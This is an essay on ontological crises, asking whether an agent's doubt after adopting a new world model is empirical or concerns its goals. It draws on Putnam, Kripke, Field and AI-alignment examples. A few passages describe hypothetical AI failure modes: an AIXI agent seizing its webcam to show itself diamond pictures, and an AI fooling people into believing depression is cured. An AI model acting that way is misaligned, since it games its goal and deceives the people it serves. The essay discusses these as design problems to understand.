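# Whether uncertainty over ontologies is empirical uncertainty or uncertainty about one's own goals

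## World models, goals and three kinds of doubt

An agent acts on some description of its surroundings. Philosophers and computer scientists call this description, made up of states, objects and properties, an ontology or world model. Goals are usually defined in the same terms. Somebody who wants a warm house has a model that includes houses and warmth, and a chess program has one that includes pieces and squares. If the agent adopts a better model, the new one may lack the things that the goal mentions. The agent may then be unsure both what the world is like and what it should now want, and theorists disagree about whether these are separate problems. Some hold that the agent merely lacks facts and that its goal stays the same. Others hold that the goal itself has become unclear, or even that it has no definite content in the new terms.

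The standard theory of choice takes the goal as given. A utility function assigns each state of a world model a number showing how good that state is by the agent's goal. Agents rarely know exactly what an act will lead to, so under the theory, they should choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the act's possible utilities, each weighted by its probability. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. With the umbrella she stays dry but encumbered, which has utility 5 in any weather. Without it she gets 0 if it rains and 10 if it does not. Taking the umbrella therefore has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it.

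The walker is uncertain only about the weather. She knows how much she minds getting wet, and no forecast will change that. Her uncertainty is empirical, meaning that she is unsure what the world is like while her goal stays fixed.

### The robot that collects spare change

The computer engineer Wei Dai illustrated the harder case with a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. In its world model, everyday objects are basic and obey something like high-school physics, with rudimentary psychology for people and pets. Its utility function takes a list of such objects, with their shapes and colours, and returns a number. A prankster then "upgrades" the robot's world model to modern particle physics, so the utility function receives particles instead of objects. It has no value for an input of that type, so it returns an error, and the robot's control program crashes.

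The coins have not changed, and the new model is more accurate than the old one, but the robot has no rule for getting from arrangements of particles to the things its utility function counts. This is an ontological crisis, which occurs when an agent's goal is defined in terms of one world model and the agent comes to believe another. De Blanc (2011) named the problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*.

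Dai was mainly interested in people. The basic entities in people's everyday model are oneself, other people and dumb matter, and pain is something like a label attached to a person. A human being can be selfish simply by treating the object marked "self" differently from the rest. Physics has no such labels, so an agent whose model contained only particles would first need a detailed description of itself. Dai thought that losing one's faith in God is a mild crisis at most by this measure, because the former believer's model loses only the gods and keeps the self, other people and matter.

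According to Dai, people who accept modern physics don't crash like the robot because they keep their old model and patch it. They keep their everyday objects and values unchanged, and add rules of thumb for using physics in the limited circumstances where they need a better prediction. Dai thought this rather clever, since people never have to decide which patterns of particle movement constitute pain or oneself. But the patch works only while everyday categories still fit the world well enough. Dai doubted that it would keep working in a future where a mind could run in many copies, or where several minds could merge into a group with no clear boundaries between its members.

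Dai's other, bleaker reaction was that there may be no principled translation. Evolution put human world models together piecemeal, and many people dislike settling moral questions arbitrarily, so a translation would have to be principled enough to satisfy them. Dai thought this possibility deserved more attention than it gets, but did not argue that the search must fail. There could also be too many translations. If a translation only has to keep the robot collecting change in ordinary houses, a great many qualify, and they differ only over things that ordinary houses never contain. A robot with too many translations is not obviously better off than a robot with none, because it still has no basis for choosing one.

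### Three doubts that run together

Suppose an engineer repairs the robot so that it can consider both models and give each a probability. (A robot that had never thought of particle physics would have a different problem, because it could not list the possibilities. Bradley and Drechsler (2013) call this state space uncertainty in *Types of uncertainty*.) The repaired robot can still be in doubt in several ways, which are easy to confuse in discussions of ontological crises.

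An agent may be unsure which model of the world is true. Experiments can provide evidence about this, as with any other question of physics, and nearly everyone agrees that the doubt is empirical. The same is true of doubts about details within a model, such as whether there is a coin under the sofa.

An agent may also doubt what its goal refers to within a given model, even when it takes that model to be true. *Ontology identification*, an article on the design of artificial agents, gives the example of a program whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible, where the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The programmers know about atoms but nothing about nuclei. The program later discovers that atoms have nuclei and that some carbon atoms, those of carbon-14, have two extra neutrons. These atoms are heavier than ordinary carbon but form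 the same chemical bonds. The program may know all the physical facts about a crystal of carbon-14, including its mass and chemistry, and still not know whether it counts as diamond.

The article compares this with the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person, meaning "should we care a lot about chimpanzees?" People are used to caring about whole human minds. They then learn that minds have parts, and that chimpanzees have some of the abilities that make up a human mind, such as empathy and means-end planning, but lack others, such as recursive language. Even if everyone agrees on those facts, how much to care remains an open question. Bradley and Drechsler's term "ethical uncertainty" fits this case. It describes the position of an agent who cannot assign precise utilities to the consequences of acts.

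In practice, the two doubts are harder to distinguish than these examples suggest. Take a diamond-making program whose utility function counts only carbon atoms that are basic constituents of the universe, and gives every universe without them the same value. After learning nuclear physics, the program acts entirely for the sake of the tiny remaining probability that atoms are basic after all, because nothing it does can matter in the universes it now thinks likely. *Ontology identification* points out that a program that gave the new physics zero probability would behave identically. So an agent's behavior may not show whether it disbelieves a model or believes it but has no preferences within it.

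Even if the robot has one utility function for the everyday model and another for the physical model, it can still be uncertain about how their scales compare. To average over the two models, it must add utilities from both, and the sum is meaningful only if a unit of utility is worth the same in each.

In the umbrella example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy keeps the order of the walker's three outcomes but changes the numbers to 8 for walking dry and free, 4 for carrying the umbrella and 2 for getting wet. Carrying it is now worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it at home. The gaps between the numbers therefore matter, as well as their order. The unit does not matter, because multiplying all the original numbers by ten still favors the umbrella, 50 to 40. But doubling only the original numbers for dry weather changes the advice, because carrying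 the umbrella is then worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 and leaving it is worth 0.4 × 20 = 8.

The walker has a single set of preferences covering both rain and sunshine, so there is no reason to double the utilities in one column and leave the other alone. But Alice's and Bob's utilities express two separate sets of preferences. If no preferences span both people, a 10 for Alice is not the same amount as a 10 for Bob. Likewise, if an agent has a separate utility function for each world model, a 10 under one model may not be the same amount as a 10 under another.

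Whether it does is in dispute, and so is the doubt about what the goal picks out. Perhaps both appear only because the robot's makers specified its goal badly. If the goal was always about coins, whatever coins turn out to be, then whether an arrangement of particles is a coin is an empirical question, and one utility function covers both models just as one covers both kinds of weather. If the goal was only about objects in the old model, then somebody still has to decide what the robot should want now, and knowing the physics won't settle that.

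### An unknown answer and a missing one

Doubt about what a goal picks out could be either goal uncertainty or goal indeterminacy. Goal uncertainty means that there is an answer to what the goal requires, but the agent doesn't know it. Goal indeterminacy means that there is not yet an answer to what the goal requires in some world model.

The essay *Value uncertainty* gives an example of goal uncertainty. Cameron values the wellbeing of his future self, but may come to accept that people do not fundamentally keep the same identity over time. He would then have to find a new way to map his concern onto the world. The essay classifies this as uncertainty about what a person's values would be if his knowledge improved, and it proposes treating it like other unknowns, for example by working out which discoveries would change his values and in which direction. This approach makes sense if there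 is something definite that Cameron would come to value. The essay also warns that a conflict between values can be mistaken for uncertainty about them. Dana values both maximizing welfare and absolutely respecting people's rights, which conflict. She may try to discover which of these values she "really" holds, even though she holds both and is not uncertain about either.

One possible case of indeterminacy comes from Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, which imagines people who value warmth for its own sake and have always lumped together the "heat" of a fireplace and the "heat" of chili peppers. They then learn that the two have quite different physical bases. They might go on valuing both, or they might change how they feel about one. Their old attitude did not distinguish the two, so it is not obvious that it already settled whether they should value both.

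J. Robert G. Williams thinks it matters to a person who has to act whether the answer is hidden or absent. His *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (2014) begins, "Sometimes, the facts run out," and uses the Cabinet, a machine borrowed from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen, to show what follows when they do. Alpha enters the Cabinet and Omega comes out. Alpha cares only about what happens to himself. A broker offers him an investment: he pays a small sum now, which means giving up a last party, and Omega receives thousands.

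Williams first considers a machine that works by chance. Alpha survives as Omega with probability 0.5 and otherwise dies. Investing has utility 100 if Alpha is Omega and −100 if he is not. Refusing has utility 10 if he is and −90 if he is not. The expected utilities are 0 for investing and −40 for refusing, so Alpha should invest. Williams then sets the machine's dials so that it is indeterminate whether Omega is Alpha. The four utilities can stay the same, but Alpha no longer has probabilities for the two cases, because no hidden fact settles which one holds. Without probabilities, he has "no recipe for aggregating" the utilities across the two cases, as Williams puts it.

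Some philosophers, known as epistemicists, deny that such cases exist. They think even vague terms have sharp boundaries that we cannot discover. On their view, there is a fact about whether Alpha is Omega, so his uncertainty is of the ordinary kind. The same disagreement arises over the word "coin" in the robot's case.

How an agent should choose depends on which kind of doubt it has. If it doubts only which model is true, it can weight its utilities by the models' probabilities and act. If it is uncertain about its goal, it also needs probabilities for what the goal requires, and may do well to investigate before committing. If the goal is indeterminate, there is nothing yet for an investigation to find, so the agent has to settle what the goal requires or choose by some other rule.

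There are three competing positions on which description fits an agent in an ontological crisis. The first is that the goal is fixed by what it refers to, so the robot's goal was about the coins themselves, and by learning particle physics the robot only learns more about them. The second is that the goal has no settled meaning in the new model, because several ways of translating it into that model fit everything about the agent equally well. The third is that the goal already specifies what to value under each model, so the agent only needs to find out which model is true.

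## The view that the goal is fixed by what it refers to

Someone who thinks the robot's goal was about coins, whatever coins turn out to be, holds a form of externalism. Externalism is the view that what a term or goal is about depends partly on the world outside the agent and not only on the agent's description. If it is true, the robot's goal still refers to something after the robot learns particle physics, because coins consisted of particles all along. The view owes most to the philosophers Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke, who argued in the 1970s that people can refer to things they describe badly or know almost nothing about. Neither was writing about ontological crises, so anyone who uses their arguments here has to extend them from words to goals.

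### Twin Earth and blue gold

In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), Putnam argued against the idea that a speaker's state of mind determines what her words apply to. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is almost exactly like Earth. The liquid in its rivers looks and tastes like water, quenches thirst and is called "water", but it is a different compound from H₂O, with a long formula that Putnam abbreviates to XYZ. Visitors from Earth might take it for water at first, but after a chemical analysis they would report that "water" on Twin Earth means XYZ.

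Now go back to 1750, when nobody on either planet knows the chemistry. Oscar lives on Earth and has a counterpart on Twin Earth with the same feelings, thoughts and inner monologue. Both associate "water" with a clear, drinkable liquid that falls as rain. Putnam holds that Oscar's word nevertheless applied to H₂O in 1750, just as it does today, while his counterpart's applied to XYZ. So two people can be in the same state of mind and yet be talking about different stuff. (Human bodies are mostly water, so the two men can't match molecule for molecule, but the argument also works with substances that bodies don't contain.)

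Putnam's explanation is that people learn such words from samples. Someone who points at a glass and says "this is water" means that anything counts as water if it is the same liquid as what is in the glass and the other stuff people call water. Whether another liquid is the same depends on its nature, which may take centuries to discover. People also rely on other speakers to identify what a word refers to. Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still applied to elms because others could.

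Kripke reached a similar view in *Naming and Necessity*, lectures he gave in 1970. All that many people know about the logician Kurt Gödel is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Suppose that a man called Schmidt actually did the work and Gödel stole the manuscript. If "Gödel" simply meant "the man who proved incompleteness", these people would have been talking about Schmidt. Kripke thought it obvious that they would have been talking about Gödel and believing something false about him. Their use of the name goes back through a chain of speakers to Gödel.

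The same goes for kinds of stuff. People recognize gold partly by its yellow color, but an optical illusion could be making a blue metal look yellow. If scientists discovered this, they would announce that gold is blue, not that there is no gold. Iron pyrite looks a lot like gold but isn't gold. Kripke concluded that a description can help people pick out what a word refers to without being what the word means.

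### From words to wants

Tyler Burge, in *Other Bodies* (1982), extended Putnam's conclusion from words to thoughts. He argued that the two Oscars also have different beliefs, since they are thinking about different liquids. Desires seem to work the same way. Suppose Oscar wants a barrel of water, and a trickster sells him a barrel of XYZ, which he drinks without ever finding out. According to the externalist, Oscar did not get what he wanted, much as a collector who wanted a Vermeer but bought a forgery did not get one, even if she died happy with it. If someone objects that Oscar only wanted to quench his thirst, the externalist can agree that he had this goal too, and that XYZ satisfied it.

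On this view, a person who wanted water before modern chemistry already wanted H₂O. When she learned the formula, her belief about water changed but her goal did not. Arbital makes the same argument about heat. If someone values heat and learns that it is disordered kinetic energy, the heat she valued is still there in the warm water, and the vibrating particles are not a lesser substitute for it. She may lack the right emotional response, because a picture of vibrating particles does not feel warm. Arbital's remedy is to make a habit of imagining warmth whenever she thinks of them.

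If goals work like this, doubt about what a goal refers to fits easily into the standard theory of choice. Suppose a program's goal is to make as much as possible of whatever crystal is in a certain tray. It assigns probability 0.8 to the crystal being diamond and 0.2 to it being moissanite, a similar-looking compound of silicon and carbon. It can build a factory that makes 100 kilograms of diamond or one that makes 300 kilograms of moissanite. If its utility is the number of kilograms it makes of the crystal in the tray, the diamond factory has an expected utility of 0.8 × 100 = 80 and the moissanite factory has 0.2 × 300 = 60. But if a chemical test would reduce output by only five kilograms, the program should test first and then build the right factory, which has an expected utility of 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 295 = 135.

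In a sense the program is uncertain about its goal, but this uncertainty is empirical, like the walker's uncertainty about the weather. There is also no problem of scale, because a kilogram of the right crystal has the same value whichever crystal that is. This is a large part of the empirical reading's appeal.

### The atomic diamond maximizer

The diamond-making program shows what can go wrong when a designer ties a goal to a description instead. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, chose diamond because it seemed easy to define. He defines carbon as any nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons. The utility of a history of the universe is the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. Carbon-14 counts only because Yudkowsky already knew about neutrons and wrote them into the definition.

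Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, also by Yudkowsky, discusses what programmers might build if they knew less. It begins with AIXI, an idealized agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about how its actions affect what it senses, where each hypothesis is a program that predicts its next input. One of these programs may well contain a detailed model of the world, but there is no general rule for finding the diamonds in it. The designers can interpret only the predicted inputs, such as a stream of bits from a webcam. Telling AIXI to aim for pictures of diamonds would not help, because it would take control of the webcam and show itself pictures.

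The programmers, who have never heard of nuclei, restrict the hypotheses to simulated universes of classical atoms. Arbital calls the resulting agent AIXI-atomic. Its models represent a carbon atom as an object of type 6 with a list of the atoms bonded to it. For each possible future, the agent counts the type-6 objects bonded to exactly four others of type 6. It takes the action with the highest expected count, as the standard theory recommends. A fixed rule converts the simulated light that falls on its webcam into the data it should expect to see.

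Then AIXI-atomic sees the results of quantum experiments. Our universe is not among its hypotheses, so it settles on the simplest atomic universe that would produce the same data. This universe contains an enormous computer, built of classical atoms, that simulates nuclear and quantum physics and controls what the webcam shows. The agent then tries to maximize diamond in the universe outside the computer. It doesn't count the diamonds on Earth, because it believes they are only simulated. Arbital says it is not obvious how such an agent would behave.

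Arbital contrasts this with the common-sense reaction of deciding that a carbon atom is "really" a nucleus with six protons and continuing to make diamonds. It calls this "utility rebinding" and says that nobody has a formula for it. An externalist would say that the programmers never needed a formula for their own goal, because they wanted diamond and diamond always had nuclei, but that they built a machine with a different goal. AIXI-atomic is like an admirer of Gödel who learns about the theft and transfers his admiration to Schmidt because Schmidt fits the description.

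But this diagnosis implies that externalism cannot be true of every possible agent. AIXI-atomic's goal is about type-6 objects, since nothing in its design makes it defer to samples of diamond. Externalism describes agents that try to keep track of a thing even when their description of it changes, as people usually do. Whether it describes Wei Dai's robot depends on how the robot works. If the robot's utility function is just a rule for lists of everyday objects, then perhaps only its owner had a goal about coins.

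### Learning what the goal is about

Arbital considers having the agent ask its programmers when it is unsure how to reinterpret its goal. But if its definition of a programmer mentions carbon atoms, it may lose track of the programmers too. A commenter on the article argues that an agent that had learned what a programmer is would not have this problem. It could repeat the learning process under the new physics. More likely, its beliefs about what "programmer" refers to would adjust automatically as its beliefs about physics changed, and would even help shape those beliefs. Human experience supports this, since people who learn about quarks can still find their mothers.

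The commenter thinks the supposed problem is an artifact of the diamond example, which is so simple that people are tempted to write down a model of the world and define diamond within it. According to a follow-up comment, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had independently responded in much the same way. The commenter accepts that it is hard to get an agent to care about things in the real world at all. But that is a problem about how to give an agent a goal, and it would exist even if physics never changed.

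A commenter on Dai's post about the robot argues more generally that our goals concern the things in our mental map of the world, and that the world produces that map. Let *f* be the process that turns a state of the world *w* into a map, and let *v* be the process that turns a map into a judgment of value. Then *v*(*f*(*w*)) is already a judgment about the world, even if nobody can yet describe *w* in terms of particles. An objector asked what process could take every state of the world as input. The reply was that people get better at describing how their judgments depend on the world as they learn more about it. On this account, preferences never become undefined. They seem to because, once people understand their own judgments better, they dislike some of what they find and don't know how to improve it.

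This argument shows that a goal need not become undefined when physics changes, but it does not establish Putnam's claim. XYZ would produce the same map in Oscar's head as H₂O, so *v*(*f*(*w*)) gives the two liquids the same value, yet Oscar is supposed to want only H₂O. Similarly, a convincing hologram of a coin would have the same value as a real coin. One could correct *f* for mistakes, but calling the hologram a mistake assumes that the coins in the map already refer to real coins, which is the claim in dispute.

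The AI researcher Abram Demski has an example that leaves more room for mistakes. It concerns latent variables, which a model posits to explain observations but nobody observes directly. People usually talk about depression as one hidden condition, but many psychologists think it is a set of phenomena that reinforce one another. Suppose that people could only think of it as a single condition and wanted an AI to eliminate it. The AI understands all the linked phenomena but has no variable for depression. It shouldn't just convince people that depression has been cured, and it would do a poor job if it relied on their crude model.

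To illustrate trust in experts, Demski imagines a psychiatrist with a philosophy degree and a doctorate in research psychology who has won a Nobel Prize for a theory of depression that led to better treatments. You might well trust her judgment of how depressed someone is more than your own. So your model can include a variable that you believe someone else tracks better than you do. You believe that her estimates correlate robustly with the true value. Correlation with your own estimates is different, because an AI could achieve it by fooling you.

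This resembles Putnam's reliance on people who can tell elms from beeches, and it shows how someone could hand a goal over to an agent with a better world model. But Demski does not go as far as Putnam, because he thinks that hidden variables may not objectively exist, so the people who use them decide what would count as a more accurate model. The psychiatrist is then an authority on depression only by her patients' standards. If those standards don't settle a case, it may have no correct answer.

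### What a sample is a sample of

Externalism relies on samples, and a sample belongs to many kinds at once. The diamond in a ring is also a piece of carbon, a gemstone, a transparent solid and something that formed deep underground. If somebody points at it and asks for more of the same, the pointing alone doesn't settle which kind they mean. Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as", because the person has to be pointing at the stone *as* a member of one kind rather than another. Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny discuss it at length in *Language and Reality* (1987).

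One externalist reply appeals to the causal history of the word. People have applied "diamond" to many stones, including some in drill bits and some made in laboratories, so not all of the samples are gemstones or came from underground. The more varied the samples, the fewer kinds they all belong to. Arbital lists a similar idea for machines, which is to identify diamonds as the causes of pictures of diamonds. This might even help an agent with hypotheses as narrow as AIXI-atomic's. The agent would still believe in the giant computer, but it would trace the pictures to a pattern inside the simulation, and by trying to make more of that pattern it would make diamonds in our world.

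Defining a goal by its causal history also means that past events fix the goal. Under Arbital's proposal, an agent would treat the boundaries of what it values as a historical fact, so it would have no reason to change the world in order to change what counts. An agent that could redefine diamond by relabeling some coal could otherwise succeed easily.

But causal history doesn't fully determine what the goal refers to. A picture of a diamond has many causes, including the light, the lens and the photographer, and the agent needs to know which of them to pursue. Arbital also describes a stranger problem, which it credits to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. A distant superintelligence could simulate many copies of the agent, leaving the agent unable to tell whether it was one of them. The most probable cause of its data would then be whatever the superintelligence chose.

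However many samples there are, they may also fail to settle new cases. A comment on *Implications of automated ontology identification*, a forum post about whether a machine can extend a human concept beyond the examples it has seen, explains that two situations could supply the same labeled examples and background information, even though the right answer about some new case is yes in one and no in the other. The machine receives the same input in both, so it must give the same answer, which will be wrong in one of them. To be safe, it has to decline to say yes.

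An externalist can reply that the machine can learn from the samples as well as the labels. If the two situations differ in the hidden nature of the samples, the machine can examine them. This works for the tray of crystals, but not if all the physical facts are the same and the situations differ only in which kind the word picked out. Natural diamonds, for example, are about 99% carbon-12 and 1% carbon-13, with practically no carbon-14. "Carbon with any number of neutrons" and "carbon with six or seven neutrons" therefore both fit them almost perfectly, and examining the stones further won't help the machine choose between the two descriptions.

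Putnam was aware of some of this. He said that two samples are the same liquid if they share the important physical properties, and that which properties are important depends on people's interests. He also discussed jade, a name for two minerals with different compositions, jadeite and nephrite. He thought that if Earth's lakes had contained plenty of both H₂O and XYZ, it would have been correct to say that there were two kinds of water. So the word "water" refers to a hidden structure only if most of the samples share one.

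Externalists can therefore say that the speaker's intentions also help fix what a word refers to. Devitt and Sterelny concluded that a person who names a kind from a sample must also have in mind some description of the sort of kind she means, such as "substance" or "animal". This seems right about goals, since a jeweler and a drill maker may point at the same stone and want different things. Most chemists count heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, as water. But an animal that drank nothing else would eventually die, so Oscar would not want heavy water in his barrel if he meant to drink it.

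The reply has a drawback, because it puts part of what fixes the goal back inside the agent's head. The intentions may also be too coarse to settle what the goal refers to, since nobody in 1750 had any intentions about isotopes. Joseph LaPorte argues in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* (2004) that scientists who meet such cases often make a vague term more precise, rather than discover what it had always referred to. If he is right about "water", Oscar's goal left open a question that chemistry could not settle.

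David Lewis offered externalists another resource, now known as reference magnetism, in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) and *Putnam's Paradox* (1984). He held that some properties are more natural than others and that words tend to refer to the more natural ones. The most natural properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge. Other properties are less natural the longer it takes to define them in those terms. A word refers to the candidate that does best on a combination of naturalness and fit with how people use the word. For example, the property of being diamond if formed before 2100 and glass if formed later fits every diamond anyone has seen so far, but it is too unnatural for "diamond" to refer to it. Naturalness may also decide the question of carbon-14, because "any number of neutrons" defines a simpler kind than "six or seven".

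Arbital describes a similar hope for machines. If an agent framed its hypotheses in a rich enough language of objects, causes and categories, its best theory of the world might already include diamond as a natural category, say number 803,844. The designers would then only need a way to find that category, such as searching for small things that bond to four similar things, and they could repeat the search whenever the agent changed its model.

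This is more plausible for diamond than for most of what people care about. A definition of "coin" in terms of fundamental physics would be absurdly long, since it would have to cover mints and governments, and many rival definitions would be about as long. Pain may be a harder case, if different physical states can amount to pain in different creatures. Philosophers call this multiple realizability, and Pärnpuu (2016) lists it among the issues raised by the ontology identification problem in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*. Lewis also gave no exact rule for trading naturalness against fit, so where two candidates are close, his theory may not determine which is the referent.

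Moral words pose a further difficulty. In the early 1990s, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons described a Moral Twin Earth, where people use "good" much as we do, to guide and assess action, but a different property regulates their use of the word. If "good" worked like "water", we and they would be talking about different things. Horgan and Timmons thought it much more natural to say that we would disagree about what is good. If so, the samples from which someone learned the word do not fix what she is aiming at when she tries to do good, and she could not find out what that is just by investigating them.

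### Goals about things that do not exist

Eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston. No such substance exists, and burning things usually combine with oxygen from the air. Suppose that a chemist's goal had been to collect as much phlogiston as possible. According to externalism, he can never collect any. If his utility is the amount he collects, it is zero in every world without phlogiston, whatever he does. Unless his goal also covers what to do in that case, he will act only on the slim chance that modern chemistry is wrong. AIXI-atomic is in the same position, but the chemist got there by having a goal about a substance he wrongly believed was real.

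A purely causal theory of reference does not easily imply that "phlogiston" refers to nothing. Oxygen was a large part of what caused the flames that the chemists were trying to explain. If "phlogiston" referred to whatever was responsible for burning, then the chemists were talking about oxygen and were wrong about nearly everything it does. Most philosophers find that too generous. Stathis Psillos, in *Scientific Realism* (1999), requires the referent of a theoretical term to have the core properties that were supposed to explain the phenomena. Nothing has the core properties attributed to phlogiston, so on his account the word refers to nothing.

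The same term can also refer to something on one occasion and to nothing on another. Joseph Priestley produced oxygen in the 1770s and called it "dephlogisticated air" (air without phlogiston). Philip Kitcher argued in *Theories, Theorists and Theoretical Change* (1978) that Priestley sometimes used the phrase for the gas he had made and breathed, and then it referred to oxygen. When he used it for whatever remains after phlogiston is removed from air, it referred to nothing. So if Priestley wanted more of the gas he had enjoyed breathing, his goal stayed the same when chemists abandoned phlogiston. But if he wanted air without phlogiston, any air would have met his goal, because phlogiston does not exist.

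For Psillos, a term keeps its reference only if enough of the old description is true of something in the new model. This is easy to judge for water and phlogiston. It is harder for terms like Newtonian mass, which seems to correspond to more than one quantity in later physics, and may be harder still for "person" or "self".

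## The view that the goal has no settled meaning in the new model

Newton's word "mass" is the best-known example of a successful scientific term that may never have referred to one thing. Hartry Field made this case in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). Einstein's theory of relativity contains two quantities that could be Newton's mass. A body's rest mass is the same at any speed. Its relativistic mass is its total energy divided by *c*², where *c* is the speed of light, so it grows as the body speeds up. At speed *v* it equals the rest mass multiplied by γ = 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²). At everyday speeds γ is so close to 1 that a one-kilogram bag on an airliner gains only about a third of a billionth of a gram of relativistic mass. None of Newton's measurements could have distinguished the two quantities.

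Newton thought of mass as the quantity of matter in a body. According to *Origins of Mass* (2012), he took it for granted that motion does not affect a body's mass and that mass is conserved. He also held that a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity. No single quantity in relativity has all these properties.

| Newtonian principle | Rest mass | Relativistic mass |
|---|---|---|
| A body's mass does not depend on its speed | True | False |
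| Momentum is mass times velocity | False | True |
| The mass of a whole is the sum of the masses of its parts | False | True |
| The masses in an isolated system always add up to the same total | False | True |
| Force is mass times acceleration | False | False |

Relativistic mass fails the last principle because a fast body resists a forward push more than a sideways one. A body with a rest mass of 1 kg, moving at 0.8 of the speed of light, resists a forward push as if its mass were 4.63 kg and a sideways push as if its mass were 1.67 kg.

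Field concentrated on the first two principles. Newton was right that mass doesn't vary with speed only if "mass" meant rest mass, and right about momentum only if it meant relativistic mass. Field could find no fact about Newton or his contemporaries that favored one reading over the other. They had never had to choose, and their scales and pendulums had been in causal contact with both quantities. Saying that the word referred to nothing would be worse, because then it would not have been true to say that the Earth has more mass than the Moon.

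Field concluded that the word partially referred to each quantity. A Newtonian sentence is true if it holds on both readings and false if it fails on both. The sentence about the Earth and the Moon is therefore true. "Momentum is mass times velocity" is neither true nor false, because it holds on only one reading.

### As much mass as possible

Suppose somebody in 1700 builds an agent that values mass for its own sake and wants there to be as much of it as possible. The agent later learns relativity, and can then produce either three 1 kg bodies at rest or two 1 kg bodies moving at 0.8 times the speed of light. The three bodies at rest have 3 kg of both rest mass and relativistic mass. The two moving bodies have 2 kg of rest mass and, since γ = 1/√(1 − 0.64) ≈ 1.67, about 3.33 kg of relativistic mass. The agent should make the three bodies if its goal was about rest mass and the two bodies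 if its goal was about relativistic mass.

Unlike the program with the crystal in its tray, the mass-maximizing agent cannot run a test to decide between the two readings. It already knows all the relevant physics, and however precisely it measures the speed, energy and rest mass of every body, the results will be compatible with both.

Field called it a refinement when scientists narrow a term to fewer of the things it partially referred to. The word is also useful for goals, where a refinement is one acceptable way of making a goal precise in a new world model. "As much rest mass as possible" and "as much relativistic mass as possible" are both refinements of the agent's goal, since each agrees with everything the agent's builder could have checked in 1700.

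There are more than two refinements, because each reading leaves further choices open. Rest mass isn't additive, so the total depends on whether the agent adds up the rest masses of the bodies or treats them as a single object. The rest mass of a composite object depends on the total energy and total momentum of its parts (McQueen 2015, *Mass Additivity and A Priori Entailment*). If the two moving bodies travel side by side, the pair has a rest mass of 2 kg. If they fly apart in opposite directions, their momenta cancel and the pair's rest mass is 3.33 kg, although each body still has a rest mass of 1 kg.

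Relativistic mass depends on who is measuring. For an observer travelling alongside the two moving bodies, those two have a total mass of 2 kg, and the three bodies "at rest" have a total mass of 5 kg. An agent that measured mass from its own point of view could make nearly everything in the universe more massive by speeding up, which nobody in 1700 would have recognized as success.

Measuring mass by its gravitational pull gives yet another quantity. *Relativistic mass and modern physics* (2011) describes a heavy object that passes a small particle at high speed. The sideways pull on the particle corresponds to a mass of γ(1 + *v*²/*c*²) times the object's rest mass. By that measure, the two moving bodies would have a mass of about 5.47 kg.

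### Whether physics picks a winner

Most physicists now use "mass" for rest mass alone. John Earman and Arthur Fine argued in *Against Indeterminacy* (1977) that Newton's word had referred to rest mass too. The four-dimensional notation that physicists often use for relativity helps their case. In it, momentum is rest mass times a four-dimensional velocity, so rest mass satisfies versions of both principles that Field thought it could not satisfy together. But this works only because "momentum" and "velocity" have new meanings, and someone who prefers relativistic mass can keep the old ones.

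McQueen appeals instead to David Lewis's idea that words tend to refer to the more natural of the candidates. Rest mass, like the fundamental laws, is the same for every observer, which makes it more like a fundamental property. McQueen concludes that Newton was talking about rest mass and was mistaken in thinking it additive. This is probably the best argument for a determinate answer, but not everyone ranks the candidates this way. Petkov's *On Relativistic Mass* defines mass as the resistance a particle offers to acceleration. That resistance increases with speed, so he regards relativistic mass as an integral part of the theory. Petkov and McQueen would predict the same result for any experiment on a moving particle.

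Norton (2017), in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*, offers a more general defense of stable reference. If the coins in a bag weigh about 5 grams each and 51 grams together, there are ten of them, because coins don't come in fractions. Similarly, a word can keep its reference despite errors in how we describe the thing it refers to, if there is nothing else nearby for it to refer to. Newton's theory and Einstein's give the Moon practically the same mass, and Norton thinks this is enough for both to refer to the same property of the Moon.

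That argument works well against Thomas Kuhn, who held that Newton and Einstein were talking about different things. It works less well against Field, because relativity supplies two candidates for what Newton was talking about, and they are too close for a coarse measurement to tell apart.

Even if naturalness settles what the *word* meant, it may not settle what somebody *wanted*. A person who wants mass for a battering ram wants momentum, so she should prefer relativistic mass whatever physicists mean by the word. The agent in the example has no further purpose like hers to guide the choice, because it values mass for its own sake. So an agent may have the least guidance in hard cases about the goals that matter most to it. A designer could add a rule that the agent should always prefer the most natural candidate, but then the designer would be deciding what the goal means rather than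 discovering it.

### Jade, caloric and electricity

LaPorte's history of jade suggests that ordinary names for materials can also lack a settled meaning. For thousands of years the jade that Chinese craftsmen carved was nephrite, a silicate of calcium and magnesium. In the eighteenth century large amounts of jadeite, a silicate of sodium and aluminum, began to arrive from Burma. The two stones look alike, and although carvers could tell that jadeite was different, they came to accept it as jade.

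If "jade" had worked as Putnam thought "water" did, the old samples would have fixed its reference to nephrite, and jadeite would have been a convincing imitation, like the liquid on Twin Earth. An externalist could say that the carvers changed the word's meaning. LaPorte thinks it more plausible that earlier usage hadn't settled whether jadeite was jade. If the carvers had rejected jadeite, people would now say that jade had been nephrite all along, and the earlier usage would fit that claim equally well.

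Suppose a collector in 1700 wants to own as much jade as she can, and somebody offers her a jadeite bowl. If LaPorte is right, even a complete chemical analysis of the bowl wouldn't settle whether it is the sort of thing she wanted.

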